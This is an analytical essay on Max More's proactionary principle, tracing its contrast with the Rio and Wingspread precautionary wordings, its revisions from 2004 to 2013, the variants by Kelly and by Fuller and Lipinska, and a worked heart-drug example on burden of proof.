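# The proactionary principle: the transhumanist alternative to precaution

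## The precautionary principle and the extropians' quarrel with it

The proactionary principle is a rule for deciding whether to restrict a new technology. It lets people innovate by default, and anyone who wants a ban, a delay or a licence has to make the case for one. Max More, the philosopher who founded the Extropy Institute, drafted it in 2004, after the institute ran an online conference that February. He meant it to replace the older and much better-known precautionary principle, and a lot of his wording is hard to follow without knowing that principle.

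The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require people to act against a possible harm before anyone has fully established cause and effect. Asbestos shows why the principle is appealing. Regulators disregarded the danger while the link to lung disease was unproven, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. The formal concept developed in German environmental law as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*. It received its first international endorsement in 1982, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle*, when the UN General Assembly adopted the World Charter for Nature.

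### Rio and Wingspread

Two wordings of the precautionary principle appear more often than any others. The first is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which came out of a conference of governments. It bars states from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" against "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. A minister can still decline to act because the measure costs too much or the threat is slight, but not simply because scientists are unsure.

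The second wording comes from a meeting at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation, where 32 activists, scholars, scientists and treaty negotiators agreed on a statement over a weekend in January 1998. The organisers published it in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants agreed that when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", people should take precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They wanted the proponent of the activity, rather than the public, to bear the burden of proof. They also wanted the process to be open and democratic, and to consider alternatives, including doing nothing. They complained that existing methods of risk assessment gave new products the benefit of the doubt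 and left injured people with the hard job of proving what had injured them.

More identified three ways in which wordings of the precautionary principle differ in *The Proactionary Principle*, the first public draft of his own rule. These differences are a good guide to the full range of wordings.

One difference between Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration and the Wingspread statement is how serious a threat must be. Suppose a factory's discharge might turn a stream cloudy for a week each spring. Principle 15 would not apply, because the damage is slight and temporary. The Wingspread statement sets no such threshold, so it would call for measures against a threat of any harm.

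The two texts also differ on cost. The Rio text covers only "cost-effective" measures, while the Wingspread text has no clause on cost. An environmental agreement signed by Australia's heads of government in 1992 keeps Rio's words "serious or irreversible" but leaves out "cost-effective", though it does call for decision-makers to weigh the consequences of the various options. Strictly speaking, a measure is cost-effective if no cheaper one gives the same protection. The Rio clause therefore takes in expenses such as filters and inspectors, but not obviously the good that a forbidden product would have done, which is the loss More cared about most.

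The last difference is over who must prove what. Whoever bears the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is with a new technology. According to a New Zealand Treasury summary reproduced in New World Encyclopedia, weak versions generally leave the burden with those who want precautions, whereas strong versions that reverse it require the innovator to show that the product is safe enough. Max More added that the amount of proof required also matters. Restrictions are much easier to justify under a rule that allows them on "any possibility" of harm than under one that allows them when the causal link is "not fully established".

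By that last test, the Wingspread statement is milder than More made it look, because he left out the word "fully" when he quoted it. He also misdated it to 1999. He then set beside it an unattributed "alternative formulation", which forbids anyone to introduce a new technology without scientific proof that no harm will result. This version is much stricter than either of the two famous texts, so a reader who takes it as typical will think worse of the principle than those texts warrant.

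The labels "weak" and "strong" were already in use by then. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) used Rio as an example of the weak version and Wingspread as an example of the strong one. For his argument, he took the strong principle to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk with some minimal scientific plausibility, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. This is again a little stronger than what the Wingspread participants wrote. They asked for "precautionary measures" but did not say that these had to be bans, so a warning label might be enough.

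Sunstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago and no transhumanist, had his own objection to the strong version. He thought it gives no guidance because it forbids every course of action, including inaction. For example, a government that requires long drug trials protects people from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from people who need them. People may die whether trials are long or short, so a rule against running risks forbids both. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, later defended the strong version against this line of attack, partly because it gives firms a clear message that they must research the risks of their products.

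More shared his objection to strong precaution with respected critics such as Sunstein, but he disagreed with them about the weak versions. Sunstein called these "unobjectionable and important" and set them aside. More held that all versions are "systematically skewed against economic and technological progress", which is much harder to defend. Several of his charges, for instance that adherents imagine the worst case for the technology and no bad case for the restriction, fit a strong version far better than they fit Principle 15, which has a threshold of serious damage and a clause on cost. His examples don't justify the broader claim either. He cited Alar, a chemical that regulates the growth of apples, which went off the market in 1989, three years before Rio, after what he described as a misinformed public outcry. The case is decent evidence that frightened people make poor regulators,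 but it doesn't show much about what happens when officials apply the Rio wording as written.

### What the extropians had to lose

More's associates wanted to reject even the mild version of the precautionary principle, partly because of who they were and what they hoped for.

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and restricted intelligence. The extropians were the transhumanists who gathered around the Extropy Institute and its mailing list from about 1990 to 2006. Their name comes from "extropy", a word for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) listed among their aims an "indefinite lifespan", more intelligence, and the removal of political and biological limits on what people can become. More regarded humanity as a transitional stage between its animal past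 and a posthuman future. Extropians wanted to pursue these aims in an open society. They distrusted coercive central control, and More opposed letting experts direct everyone else's affairs.

One sentence in the same document supports "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", so extropians objected only to other people's caution when the law imposed it, and not to care in general.

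To someone with these commitments, a limit on biotechnology looks very different from a limit on a pesticide. A company that loses a pesticide loses money, but a sixty-year-old who hopes medicine will learn to slow ageing may lose the treatment altogether if research stops for fifteen years, and with it, on extropian expectations, an enormous stretch of healthy life. The extropians' alarm makes sense given that hope, but their argument is only as good as the expectation behind it. If no treatment was coming in those fifteen years, the delay would do that person very little harm.

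The institute believed that people were actually proposing such limits. Its page on the 2001 gathering, in Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits*, lists several opponents. They include the bioethicist Daniel Callahan, who said that society should make longevity research "socially despicable"; Prince Charles, who said that genetic engineering of food trespasses on God's territory; and the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had called for giving up some fields of technology. The organisers described the conference as part of a "cultural counter-offensive".

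Much of this list is only talk, and a bioethicist's disapproval cannot close a laboratory. George Annas, a health lawyer interviewed for Reason's *Making the Future Safe*, gave the extropians better grounds for worry. He wanted to apply the precautionary principle to technological innovation, and he had drafted a model treaty under which the world's nations would ban reproductive cloning and all inheritable genetic changes. Environmentalists had worked out the principle largely with pollution in mind, and Annas was extending it to human biology. Even so, he called reproductive cloning a "non-issue" and valued a ban on it because the world could agree on one.

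### *Beyond Therapy* and the Vital Progress Summit

In October 2003 the extropians gained a more official opponent when the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush and was chaired by Leon Kass, published *Beyond Therapy*. This long report covers the use of biotechnology for purposes other than healing the sick, including drugs and genetic techniques that might give parents better children, improve athletic performance, slow ageing, or brighten mood and blunt painful memories.

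The institute's publicity called the report "ultraconservative", but the concluding chapter is more guarded than that label suggests. The council's members wrote that they were not condemning biotechnology, that they "eagerly embrace" it for treating illness, and that they were pointing out possible hazards and making no predictions. They also conceded that free people may reasonably take considerable physical risks for something they want badly enough.

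The council worried less about physical safety than about what people would do with the new powers even if the techniques worked perfectly, which it said raised the "bigger ethical issues". Some of its worries concerned social pressure. If most children in a class take a drug that improves memory, parents who refuse it may look neglectful, and a choice that is formally free becomes close to compulsory. Others concerned the combined effect of individual choices. The council granted that it is hard to object to one person's decision to live three healthy decades longer, but if everyone makes the same decision, the effects on society could outweigh what each person gained. It also wondered how well a society could renew itself if its members stopped ageing on schedule.

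Weak or not, these worries are not precautionary arguments in the sense of Rio or Wingspread, because they do not depend on missing scientific proof of a physical harm. Someone who believes that life without ageing would be worse will not change her mind when trials show that the treatment is safe. This was a problem for the reply the extropians were preparing. A rule about evidence and burdens of proof is a natural answer to the precautionary principle, but it is much less useful against a claim about what is worth wanting.

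More linked the two opponents by looking at the motives behind their arguments. In *Caution and the Way Forward*, More (2004) wrote that a "deep metaphysical and existential anxiety" lay behind Kass's report, Francis Fukuyama's fear of a posthuman future, and the more extreme uses of the precautionary principle. He may be right, but even a correct diagnosis of Kass's anxieties doesn't answer the point about the classroom drug.

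The institute's formal answer was the Vital Progress Summit, a two-week online discussion from 15 to 29 February 2004, chaired by the designer Natasha Vita-More, then the institute's president. Invited keynote authors would post statements for "catalyst" participants to debate, and anyone else who registered could join in. The organisers planned to produce a concise response to the precautionary principle and a statement of policy and values to set against *Beyond Therapy*. They already had a good idea of the result. The day before the summit opened, Extropy Institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004) announced that it would deliver a "ProActionary Statement" against both targets. The release also promised "critical analysis and careful assessment", but the summit was more a campaign meeting than an inquiry, so agreement among the participants is weak evidence that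 the proactionary principle is sound.

The guest list points the same way. A later release from the Extropy Institute (2004) advertised thirteen keynote speakers, and More's draft names ten who took that role:

- Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the magazine *Reason*
- Robert Freitas, author of *Nanomedicine*
- Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing at Cambridge
- Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author
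- Max More
- Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology
- Michael Shapiro, a law professor at the University of Southern California
- Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine and technology at UCLA
- Natasha Vita-More
- Roy Walford, a UCLA pathologist who wrote on extending the human lifespan

The other three were Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, the Princeton biologist Lee Silver, and Michael West, who ran Advanced Cell Technology. More thanks them in his draft only as supporters. The advertised speakers did not include Kass or Fukuyama, whose views were under discussion, or anyone from the Wingspread meeting.

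With Minsky in the background, artificial intelligence had little place in the proceedings. Kurzweil (2004), in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, came closest to discussing it. Most of his statement is about genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and argues that giving up either would be a mistake. He gives "unfriendly" AI a single sentence, in which he calls it "the most daunting challenge of all". Yet the extropians were already familiar with the subject. The institute's 2001 conference in San Jose had included a whole panel on "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence". One of the panellists was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI.

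In 2004 the immediate concern was medicine. That May, Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004) introduced More's rule to readers as an answer to opponents of stem cell therapies, regenerative medicine and longer healthy lives. More's own examples of what precaution would have prevented are chlorinated water, electricity, X-rays and travel beyond walking distance, and his examples of what it still threatened are pesticides, modified crops and medical biotechnology. He did not list thinking machines among the dangers. The closest he came was a clause that ranks risks to "human and other intelligent life" above risks to other species, which includes other intelligent life among the things to protect.

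## What the proactionary principle says and how a decision runs through it

The Vital Progress Summit ended in February 2004, but More kept revising his principle for another nine years. He compared it to Russian dolls, with a short statement on the outside and component rules inside. The short statement hardly changed in substance. Under it, people are free to innovate, and anyone considering a restriction has to follow the science, consider what would be lost by it, and keep it in proportion to the danger. The component rules changed much more, and a few of those changes could alter a decision.

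### Nine years of revision

Version 1.0, which More released for public comment in 2004, has seven components. Three of them account for most of what makes the principle distinctive. Whoever proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof. Decision-makers must estimate the opportunities they would lose by abandoning the technology. They may consider restrictions only where the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity". Most of the other components are rules for ranking risks, such as putting proven threats ahead of hypothetical ones.

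The draft gave little guidance on how to make these estimates. More told decision-makers to use available science and allow for common biases in reasoning, which is good advice but leaves them to judge their own objectivity. He addressed this in version 1.2, dated 29 July 2005, which lists ten components although he said there were nine. It required forecasters to follow an explicit procedure and disclose it, pick disinterested experts, have someone play devil's advocate, and submit the work to review panels. It also required decision-makers to hear from everyone the decision might affect, use methods no more complex than necessary, and set a trigger for reopening the decision once conditions might have changed.

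In 2004 More had addressed proposals to restrict technology. Version 1.2 also gives responsibilities to anyone considering "whether and how to develop, deploy, or restrict" a technology, so a company about to launch a product should forecast as carefully as a regulator who wants to stop it. This makes the principle fairer and less permissive.

On 8 November 2005, halfway through writing a book on the subject, More posted another draft to the extropians' mailing list. He merged two overlapping rules about priorities and added one called "Respect Tradeoffs", which kept the total at ten. He wrote that people hold different values and weigh shared values differently, so decision-makers should let them make their own tradeoffs where possible. For example, a patient with six months to live may reasonably take a drug that a healthier person would refuse.

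More's *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)* qualified this by calling for tradeoffs that are "reasonable" and "informed". A company that hides a side effect can't then defend itself by citing its customers' freedom of choice. The 2008 text also required officials to apply a restriction as narrowly as they can while keeping it effective. The 2005 version had called only for reopening decisions late enough for conditions to have changed, which could be too late to help. More now also wanted the review to come early enough for affordable corrections. He also deleted, without giving a reason, the clause that put intelligent life ahead of other species.

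The last of these texts is More's chapter in More and Vita-More's anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013). He cut the ten components to five, which he called "Pro-Actions", and moved the burden of proof from the list into a preamble, so that it applies to the whole procedure. He recommended reference-class forecasting, which predicts a project's outcome from the record of similar projects. He also made producers liable for the damage their technology causes, or users when they are at fault, and wanted swift restitution. The commentary to the 2004 draft had already preferred compensation to prohibition, but none of the draft's seven components required anyone to pay it.

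The 2013 chapter is weaker in one respect, because More dropped the trigger for reopening a decision. This is a strange omission from a principle mainly meant to prevent needless restriction. He told organisations to keep tracking new products after the initial tests, especially drugs and complex software. Tracking will catch a bad product that officials let through, but it does much less for a good product they banned, because nobody is using it.

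### One drug, step by step

More offered no formula and did not carry a full case through his components. His test for restrictions can still take a simple mathematical form, so long as the reader bears in mind that this is a reconstruction and not More's own formula:

restrict if p × H × (1 − a) > C

Here p is the probability that the technology has a harmful defect, and H is the harm the defect would do. The letter a stands for the share of that harm people could avert by adapting once the trouble appears. C is the cost of the restriction, including the benefits people go without.

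Suppose a company wants to sell a new heart drug, and scientists at the health ministry suspect it has a lethal defect. The ministry proposes a two-year ban while its scientists run more tests.

The company starts with a presumption in its favour, so it may sell the drug unless the ministry makes a case against it. Many critics reject placing the burden on the ministry. If the ministry can offer only a general unease about new drugs, the procedure ends here and the drug goes on sale.

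Next, the scientists review evidence on how similar compounds have turned out and put the chance of the defect at 10%. If the defect is real, they expect it to kill 10,000 people. They publish their method, and a colleague argues the opposite case as well as she can. Max More wanted benefits counted as fully as risks, so the ministry also estimates that the drug would save 400 lives a year.

These two kinds of estimate are seldom equally good. In *Knowing and acting*, Holbrook and Briggle (2013) describe the early use of hydraulic fracturing, in which engineers pump fluid into rock to release oil and gas. In 1949 the industry treated 332 wells, and average production rose by 75%. These figures are solid evidence of the intended effect, but they don't show what happened to groundwater. An innovator has good reason to measure the benefits early, while side effects may go unmeasured until somebody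 complains. This imbalance favours the innovator when the person complaining bears the burden of proof.

There is also a question about whether p means anything. Stirling (2016) objects to risk assessments that assign a single aggregated probability to possibilities which nobody has really pinned down, and thereby hide what the assessors don't know. I think the heart drug survives this objection fairly well, because

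ministries have a long record of other drugs to compare it with. A technology with no close relatives has no such record, and any figure for p would be closer to a guess.

The ministry then lists its alternatives, including doing nothing. It could allow sales with a warning, ban the drug for one year instead of two, or withhold it only from some patients. It also has to consider substitutes. If an older drug would save most of the same people, a ban would lead to far fewer deaths than it first appears to. This example therefore assumes that no existing treatment would save the 400 lives.

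The next step is to hear from the people affected. With the heart drug this is fairly easy, since the patients who might die of the defect are the same people who might benefit, and they can weigh the risk against the benefit. Fracturing is harder because, as Holbrook and Briggle point out, the companies collect the gains without bearing the full burden of the contamination. More's rule would give the neighbours a hearing, but he gave no method for weighing the harm to their water against other people's gains from the gas.

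The ministry next applies the test of "significant probability and severity". The heart drug's 10% chance of 10,000 deaths passes on any sensible reading, but More set no threshold for either probability or severity. A different product might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten million people. Its expected toll is 10,000, ten times that of the heart drug before any discount, yet an official who considers one in a thousand insignificant would stop here without calculating it. The problem grows as the possible harm approaches human extinction, where More's preference for immediate and proven threats also makes it worse.

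The heart drug has passed, so the ministry applies the discount for adaptation. It could withdraw the drug once deaths began to appear, and expects this would avert half of them. The expected loss is therefore 0.1 × 10,000 × 0.5, or 500 lives. A two-year ban would prevent the drug from saving 400 lives a year, or 800 in all. Since 500 is less than 800, the ban fails the test and the company may sell its drug.

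Without the discount, the expected loss would have been 1,000 lives and the ban would have passed. The two sides balance when withdrawal averts a fifth of the deaths, so the decision depends on the ministry's estimate of how quickly doctors would notice the harm. Doctors might soon spot a drug that causes a rare and distinctive illness, but they could take years to spot one that causes more heart attacks in people already prone to them.

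The sum shows only that one particular ban would lead to more deaths than it prevents, not that the drug should go on sale without conditions. If a year of testing is enough to find the defect, a one-year ban passes, because it would lead to 400 deaths and prevent 500. If a year of testing would find the defect only half the time, the ban prevents 250 expected deaths and fails. The formula leaves out this possibility because it is based on the assumption that a restriction removes the whole danger.

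A narrower measure may do better still. In 2013, More gave the example of a drug that causes birth defects but greatly helps people who aren't pregnant. Suppose all the deaths from the heart drug would occur among the tenth of patients with weak kidneys. If the benefits are evenly spread, barring those patients for two years would prevent an expected 500 deaths from the drug, but 80 patients would die whom it would have saved. The proportionate decision is to bar them and sell the drug to everyone else. A ministry would miss this option if it compared only a total ban with no ban.

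Finally, the ministry sets a review date, perhaps six months after sales begin. The discount depends on this date. If officials don't look at the deaths until the third year, they will not avert half of them, and so should not have set *a* at 0.5.

Much of this procedure resembles the European Commission's approach to precaution. Holbrook and Briggle note that the Commission's 2000 guidance on applying the precautionary principle also called for proportionality, cost-benefit analysis and continued monitoring of the science. They conclude that the two principles differ less in policymaking than they first seem to. This holds for the middle of the procedure, where both sides gather evidence and compare options. It is less convincing for the presumption at the start, the threshold of probability and the discount for adaptation, any of which can turn a ban into a permission. There was little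 practical experience to settle the question, since according to Holbrook and Briggle no official policy had cited the proactionary principle by 2013.

### Kelly's version: release, watch and redirect

Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, reduced More's ten components to five in *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, on his blog The Technium. He warned that More might not recognise the result. The five are anticipation, continuous assessment, ranking risks (including natural ones), rapid restitution for harm, and redirecting a technology instead of prohibiting it.

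Kelly starts from the claim that small early tests mostly reveal a technology's direct effects, while the worst problems usually come from indirect effects that appear only when a great many people use it. Early motorists worried about exploding engines and failing brakes, but nobody could have discovered traffic jams by testing one car. Kelly infers that no technology is ever "proven safe" and that people should keep testing each one for as long as it exists.

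Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, gives a blunter version of this advice: try a new idea at once. On his blog he also calls for laboratory tests, prototypes and pilot programmes, so he isn't asking companies to sell every new product immediately. But he removes the point at which More's officials would stop and decide, because he sets no threshold of probability and severity and doesn't have a ministry compare the harm with the losses from a ban. The heart drug would go into use early, with doctors following patients closely and somebody compensating the injured quickly. If it did more harm than good, people would look for a better use for it. Kelly's own example is DDT, which he would stop spraying on crops but keep using in households against malaria.

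More would allow a ban that passed his test, whereas Kelly thinks bans do not work. Kelly looked for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the past thousand years and found about 40, most of which lasted little longer than a technology normally takes to become obsolete. Japan outlawed guns for three centuries, but the scribes of Paris delayed printing by only 20 years. Kelly also plotted each ban's length against the year it began and concluded that bans are getting shorter.

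Kelly's plot can't support that conclusion, because he included only bans that had ended. A ban imposed in 1990 could appear in his 2010 book only if it had lasted 20 years or less, so recent bans would look short even if bans were lasting as long as ever. Kelly also concedes that whether a ban is effective while it lasts is a much harder question. That is the question that matters to the health ministry, since it wants a ban of only two years.

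More seems to have adopted some of Kelly's ideas in turn. His 2013 chapter also has five "Pro-Actions", calls for swift restitution, and treats the daily use of technology as a large experiment. He wrote that prohibition "rarely works". But he kept his test for when a restriction is justified, and Kelly offers no such test.

### Fuller and Lipinska's version: risk as a public project

Steve Fuller, professor of social epistemology at the University of Warwick, and Veronika Lipinska turned the principle into a political programme in their book *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). Fuller accepts More's default. In *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, a Breakthrough Institute interview about the book, he proposes the proactionary principle as the main rule for innovation, with precaution as a "side constraint" that its supporters must justify case by case.

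Fuller differs from More over the role of the state. More thought of innovation chiefly as a freedom that belongs to individuals, and when he recommended his principle to regulatory agencies, he added "if involved". Fuller wants government to play a central role. In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, Fuller (2014) complains that defenders of the welfare state have made it a way to protect people from threats, when it could encourage them to seize opportunities. His alternative would promote risk-taking on the scale of our ancestors' experiments, but with better monitoring, publication of the consequences, and compensation for the people it injures. As American precedents he cites the Progressive movement, the New Deal and the Great Society, all of which enlarged the federal government. The extropians distrusted central control and would have found these precedents odd.

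In an article first published on a *Guardian* blog, Fuller discusses a plan for research ships outside territorial waters, where volunteers could join experiments that ordinary review boards would consider too risky. He thinks the plan will live up to its scientific aspirations only if the organisers make every result public, good or bad. This is a useful addition to More's request that forecasters disclose their procedures. If the heart drug killed people, other companies working on similar compounds would need to know.

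Compensating a widow for her husband's death from a drug does not change p, H or a, because he is still dead. It changes who bears the loss, which justifies paying her but is a poor reason to approve the drug. More treats restitution as a response to harm that has already occurred, and he keeps a separate test for whether to restrict. Fuller relies more on compensation. He told the Breakthrough Institute that the way to improve on past risk-taking is "not by minimizing risk" but by getting clearer about adequate compensation for the errors that are bound to happen. An official who took this literally might approve a drug that fails More's test.

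Fuller and Lipinska also consider a "right" or "duty" for citizens to take part in science. The right fits More's wish to let people make their own tradeoffs, but the duty does not when someone would rather stay out of the experiment. The duty is also hard to reconcile with Fuller's hope for a world in which people are not protected from the worst consequences of their actions. Leaving people unprotected may be fair to a volunteer, but it is much harsher on someone who took part because the state told her she ought to.

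In *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, David and Meredith welcome the book's attempt to bring fairness into a movement that mostly trusts markets to distribute the benefits of technology. The book proposes that groups with a shared genetic condition pool their resources and hold property rights in their genes. David and Meredith doubt whether this would work, and they ask why anyone should call a discovery intellectual property if it immediately enters the public domain.

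They also object that Fuller and Lipinska would open the research agenda to everyone regardless of how unequally informed people are. This is a serious problem for Fuller because he measures progress by how "freely and knowledgeably" people accept greater risks. A patient who joins a trial without understanding the published results may be acting freely but not knowledgeably, so by his own measure her consent is no sign of progress.

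## Who has to prove what before a technology is restricted

The burden of proof matters only when the evidence doesn't settle whether to restrict a technology. If the heart drug has a 10% chance of a lethal defect, the ministry's two-year ban would prevent an expected 500 deaths and cause 800, so the ban is a mistake regardless of who has to make the case.

### The heart drug with poorer evidence

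Suppose instead that the drug belongs to a new family of compounds. The scientists have almost nothing to compare it with, so they can say only that the chance of the defect is between 1% and 40%. The other figures stay the same. The expected loss from selling the drug now ranges from 50 lives (0.01 × 10,000 × 0.5) to 2,000 (0.4 × 10,000 × 0.5), compared with the 800 lives that would be lost under the ban. The ban saves lives overall only if the chance of the defect is above 16%.

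Suppose a company wants to sell a drug, a ministry wants to block it, and neither can prove whether the drug is safe. Max More's proactionary principle puts the burden of proof on the ministry, so the drug goes on sale. A strong precautionary rule would keep it off the market because the company can't prove it is safe. Officials applying the two rules may reach opposite decisions even when they agree about every fact.

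Better evidence would make the burden of proof irrelevant again. If new tests narrowed the range to between 1% and 12%, the expected loss would be at most 600 lives, and the ban would fail under either rule. If they narrowed it to between 20% and 40%, the expected loss would be at least 1,000 lives, and the ban would pass under either rule.

The burden of proof also affects who looks for that evidence. A company that can sell its drug while the question is open has little reason to pay for a test that could end the sales, and Sachs defended strong precaution partly for this reason. From 2005 onwards, More asked companies to forecast carefully, but under his rule a company that forecasts badly still gets the benefit of the doubt.

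A burden of proof means little until someone specifies how much proof is enough. Suppose the scientists think every figure between 1% and 40% is equally likely. They should then be about 62% confident that the true figure is above 16% and that the ban would save lives. The ministry may ban the drug if it only has to show that this is more likely than not, but not if it has to be 90% sure.

More never specified a standard of proof. In version 1.2 of his principle, as in the 2004 draft, he added only that people should closely scrutinise every proposed restriction, which doesn't tell a judge how convinced she has to be. His test of "significant probability and severity" doesn't either, because it concerns the size of the danger and not how sure anyone must be about it. This gap can reverse the principle's effect. Suppose one ministry bears the burden of proof, as More wants, but needs only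 30% confidence in a ban to impose it. A second ministry puts the burden on the drug's maker, as the precautionary principle does, but must permit any drug whose maker is 30% confident that a ban would do net harm. The first ministry will ban more drugs than the second.

### The charge of an "illegitimate" shift

More thought that precaution "illegitimately" shifted the burden of proof. Much of his argument is that the precautionary principle's very name makes activists look like protectors of ordinary people and innovators look reckless, so that innovators end up having to prove safety. That may explain why people accept the shift, but it doesn't show that the shift is wrong, since a company with an undeserved reputation for recklessness may still have a dangerous product.

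Max More places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology because he thinks freedom to innovate is valuable. But safety from being poisoned is also valuable, so the value of innovation doesn't settle which side should prevail when the evidence is inconclusive. A stronger argument is that a state should have to justify using force against someone, as a prosecutor does. This is persuasive when a patient wants to take an untested drug, but less so when a company's product endangers people who never agreed to the risk, since they also have a claim to be left alone.

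More's best argument appeals to the common law, which, he wrote, holds people liable for the injuries they cause, in proportion to the foreseeable risk. He compared precaution to a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops an activity before the trial, but with no court, no burden of proof and nobody responsible for the harm the order does. His point about responsibility is a good one. An American court will usually make the party who asks for such an order post a bond, which can compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong, while a ministry that keeps a good drug off the market compensates nobody.

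More's comparison with the common law also helps supporters of precaution, though. Judges grant preliminary injunctions before anyone has fully proved the facts, typically because the damage would be irreparable by the time of a trial. The common law therefore has its own precautionary device, and the comparison supports a form of precaution in which a judge decides whether to impose a restriction and the party seeking it posts a bond.

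Liability fits his principle no better. A reader who commented on the Fight Aging! post about the principle connected his argument with *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand's formula in that case makes an owner negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of an accident and L is the loss it would cause. Apart from the discount for adaptation, this is the comparison the ministry made for the heart drug. It contains no presumption in favour of the barge owner. The injured party does have to prove negligence, but only on the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. More could have taken this standard from the common law along with the burden.

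Liability also comes after the injury, when the claimant has to show what caused it. Patients who take a heart drug already have heart problems, so if the drug killed 5,000 of them, their families might never be able to prove that it killed any particular one.

In his 2004 draft and again in 2005, More misquoted the Wingspread statement by leaving out "fully", a word that affects the standard of proof. A ministry may have a good deal of evidence when cause and effect are "not fully established", but hardly any when they are "not established". More called the "fully established" wording the "less drastic claim", apparently without noticing that the Wingspread statement uses it. The standard of proof is also what makes his unsourced "alternative formulation" absurd, since nobody can prove "no harm" scientifically. Requiring ministries to prove that their bans do no harm would be just as absurd,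 so the example is an argument against an impossible standard, not against putting the burden of proof on innovators.

### Doing without a burden

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, would rather put the burden of proof on neither side. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, he imagines two new pesticides, each with one preliminary study behind it. Pesticide A looks very likely to cause cancer, and pesticide B shows no sign of it. Someone who assumes the worst about anything unproven has to spend as much effort controlling B as A. Tomasik would instead give A a 0.9 chance of being carcinogenic and B a 0.4 chance, and compare the expected harms. He admits that such numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but thinks fixing the chance at 1 until someone proves otherwise is even more arbitrary.

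He says he is criticizing a popular simplification of precaution, and his objection applies equally to anyone who would treat an unproven harm as having zero probability. More doesn't go that far, because he asked for estimates of probability, but the burden of proof he sets can have the same result when those estimates are vague.

In a case like the heart drug, an arbitrary choice of starting probabilities decides whether the ban passes. If the scientists think every figure from 1% to 40% is equally likely, the average chance is 20.5%, the expected loss is 1,025 lives, and the ban passes. But they might equally reason that they don't know the order of magnitude, so the chance is as likely to lie between 1% and 2% as between 10% and 20%. The average is then about 10.6%, the expected loss is roughly 530 lives, and the ban fails. Both are reasonable ways to describe their uncertainty. Using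 expected value removes the burden of proof from the decision itself, but somebody still has to choose the starting probabilities.

Tomasik thinks expected-value reasoning alone favors going slowly with a technology unlike anything before it, such as nanotechnology that builds things molecule by molecule. His symmetrical rule can therefore be stricter than More's.

Holbrook and Briggle also want to stop arguing about the burden of proof, but for a different reason. They think both principles address the same question of how much people should know before they act. More wrote that society should let a thousand flowers bloom and inspect them for infestation. On Holbrook and Briggle's reading, precaution would have people inspect the seeds before sowing them. They put the two principles on a single scale, with a "cartoon version" of each at the ends. The proactionary cartoon permits any recklessness,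 and the precautionary one would have kept everyone in the Stone Age. Nobody serious recommends selling an unknown chemical without tests or closing down all industry, so the disagreement is about how much testing should come first.

Holbrook and Briggle propose that officials discuss the "burden of risk" instead of the burden of proof. This separates three questions: who should pay to find out how likely harm is, who should bear which possible harms, and who should remedy them. The answers can differ. For the heart drug, the company might pay for the tests and compensate the injured, while informed patients accept the remaining risk. This is an improvement, because a rule that only puts the burden of proof on the ministry gives the company no duty to produce the data. But the tests take time, and the drug is either on sale or not in the meantime. Holbrook and Briggle want people to settle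 such matters case by case, in joint discussion. If they can't agree, a default will decide the matter, and that default is in effect a burden of proof.

They are more cynical about why people pick one principle over the other, and I think more convincing. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is precautionary about fracturing rock for gas and proactionary about solar and wind power. A libertarian may come to favor precaution when the drilling is next to his own land.

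### Who decides whether the burden has been met

On 8 November 2005, a few hours after More posted his nearly final draft to the extropians' mailing list, the programmer Hal Finney wrote that he agreed with the principle but doubted it would change what regulators do, because of their incentives. He cited a business article which said that most executives expected a major failure to end their careers and an equally large success to bring only a modest reward, so they turned down risks that would have been good for the company. Finney thought regulators' incentives were worse, since they get little or no reward when an approval goes well and are penalized when it goes badly.

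If the heart drug kills people, their families will know whom to blame, but if the ministry bans it, the 800 who die without it will look like ordinary heart patients. An official who counts a death from an approved drug twice as heavily as a death from a delayed one will treat an expected 500 deaths as 1,000 and ban the drug, even at the original 10%. More's burden of proof won't stop her if her own ministry decides whether it has met that burden. His review panels and devil's advocates would help somewhat, but he provided nobody who could overrule the ministry as a court can overrule a prosecutor.

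Finney suggested, as a "toy example", that regulators should profit from the benefits of the technologies they allow and pay for the harms. He expected this to make regulators friendlier to innovation at once, but thought politicians would oppose it because it would weaken their control. He also wanted research on forecasting methods, including prediction markets, which extropians called "idea futures".

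According to the article Max More cited, forecasters who imagine scenarios tend to underestimate risk, and in business this optimism may cancel out executives' timidity. He later recommended forecasting from the record of similar projects, which should reduce the optimism. If the same errors occur in government, better forecasts without a change in incentives would lead to more bans.

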